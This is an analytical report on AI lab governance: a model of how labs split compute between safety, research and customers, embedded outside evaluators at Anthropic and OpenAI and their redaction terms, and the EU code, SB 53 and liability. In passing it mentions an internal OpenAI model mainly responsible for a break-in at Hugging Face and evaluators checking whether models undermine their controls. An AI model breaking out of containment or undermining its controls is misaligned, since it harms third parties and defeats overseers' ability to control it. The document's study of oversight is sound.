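A lab that uses more of its computing power for safety has to use less for something else. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and reaches its final level of capability in 18 months. In Gan's main scenario, customers' services are cut by 11.5%, which is enough to raise safety's share of compute to about 15%.

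Taking compute from research slows progress less than proportionally. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a lab that halves its research share works at 71% of its former speed. Its growing stock of chips limits the delay to 4.1 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the lab to the risks at each level for longer. On balance, a unit of compute taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

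Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends on how many of the research chips customers can use when the work is finished. If they can use them all immediately, each month of delay deprives them of a large increase in service. Taking compute from customers then removes 0.084 units of risk per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose much less service from a delay, and the figure for research rises to 0.111. Taking compute from research removes more risk per unit of service lost when customers end up with less than 63.5% of all compute.

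Gan adds that the answer also changes if research starts with more than about 64% of compute. At Anthropic, 73% of compute didn't go to paying customers. If all of that counts as research, Anthropic should take compute from research by Gan's threshold, but research alone may use less than 64%.

The model depends on the much stronger assumptions that a regulator can see how the lab uses every chip and enforce the split, that only one lab matters, and that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final level of capability. In the model, half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The probabilities of catastrophe come from an AI Futures Project scenario. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, customer funding lowers it to 14%.

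The most useful advice is probably Gan's finding that a lab should do more of its safety work early, because what it learns then reduces all the later risks. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the probability of catastrophe. Gan also cites a rare measurement from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. If research used between half and three-quarters of the company's compute, safety work used 3% to 4.5% of the total.

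### Outside reviewers

Outside evaluators can do failure analysis that a lab has not chosen to do itself. They used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such tests can't show whether a lab's monitors cover the models its own staff are using. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

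OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and covers their computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

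The companies keep some control over what the public reads.

| Reviewer | What the company can keep out of the published report | What the reviewer can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How the missing material limits its conclusions |
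| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access it requested, and what OpenAI refused |

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since detailed instructions for speeding up research would make the race between developers worse. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

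More worryingly, Transluce's terms would not let it tell the public if it found an internal model with a fault like the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, although it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for that break-in.

Critics also say that the assessors see too little. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports one researcher's complaint that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Such messages would show who had noticed what and whom they had told, which was central to much of what went wrong before the break-in. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can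 ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four groups good choices but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's part, mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks to Mowshowitz like contract work.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more basic objection. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, but Karpf argues that banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run. Embarrassment has some effect on a company that sells itself as careful, but it has the least effect on a lab with no such reputation to lose, and that lab can decline to invite anyone in.

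### Legal duties and liability

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, both from 2025, apply to the developers of the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 is binding, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
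|---|---|---|
| Resources | Enough staff, money, information and compute for those who manage serious risks | No required level |
| Testing | Tests for serious risks, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies | A published account of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
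| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The EU code comes closest to regulating the division of effort, but it requires "enough" staff and compute, and labs can dispute how much that is. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A modest plan is easier to follow than an ambitious one, so developers have a reason to promise less.

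Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 12 minutes of its revenue, while a fine of 3 percent of the nine-month figure would be about $1 billion. Neither set of rules was written for the shop's refund agent, whose mistakes fall under ordinary consumer, payment and privacy law.

Liability instead makes companies pay for harm they have caused. Suppose the shop has a 5% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $200,000 in court. A safeguard that halves the chance saves an expected $5,000 a year, so it is worth buying for $3,000. If only one victim in four learns where the leak came from, the expected saving falls to $1,250, and the shop will leave the safeguard out.

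California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, other labs could spend more on containing their test systems. But if companies are liable for foreseeable harm, written warnings from their own engineers become evidence against them. Lawyers might then advise labs to write down fewer warnings, or to run fewer of the tests that produce them.

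Regulation can reduce that temptation by requiring the tests, so that a lab can't protect itself by staying ignorant. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and that liability alone won't ensure safety. Amodei also proposes mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up. Lifland supports that power but warns that the science of risk assessment is so weak that regulators would still have to make contested judgement calls.

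The usual objection to such rules is that compliance can use up the time they were meant to create for failure analysis. If the refund team has 30 hours for failure analysis and a new rule requires a report that takes 20, only 10 hours remain for trying to make its agent fail. The two-task model suggests that the problem could get worse over time. A manager can easily see whether the report is finished, but not how hard anyone tried to make the agent fail, so the team will tend to prioritize the report whenever the two compete for time.

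The objection is strongest for small teams that already look carefully for failures. If a team would otherwise have spent all 30 hours on its completion rate, writing a report takes no time away from failure analysis, and the team may discover something while writing it. A frontier lab with thousands of employees can have a few people write reports full-time without taking anyone away from testing.

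The effect of a reporting rule also depends on what the regulator asks for. A company can copy last year's description of its risk process into this year's report in an afternoon. But if the regulator asks for the number of attacks that testers tried on the new model, transcripts of the successful ones, and a list of the changes the company made in response, the company has to run the tests first.
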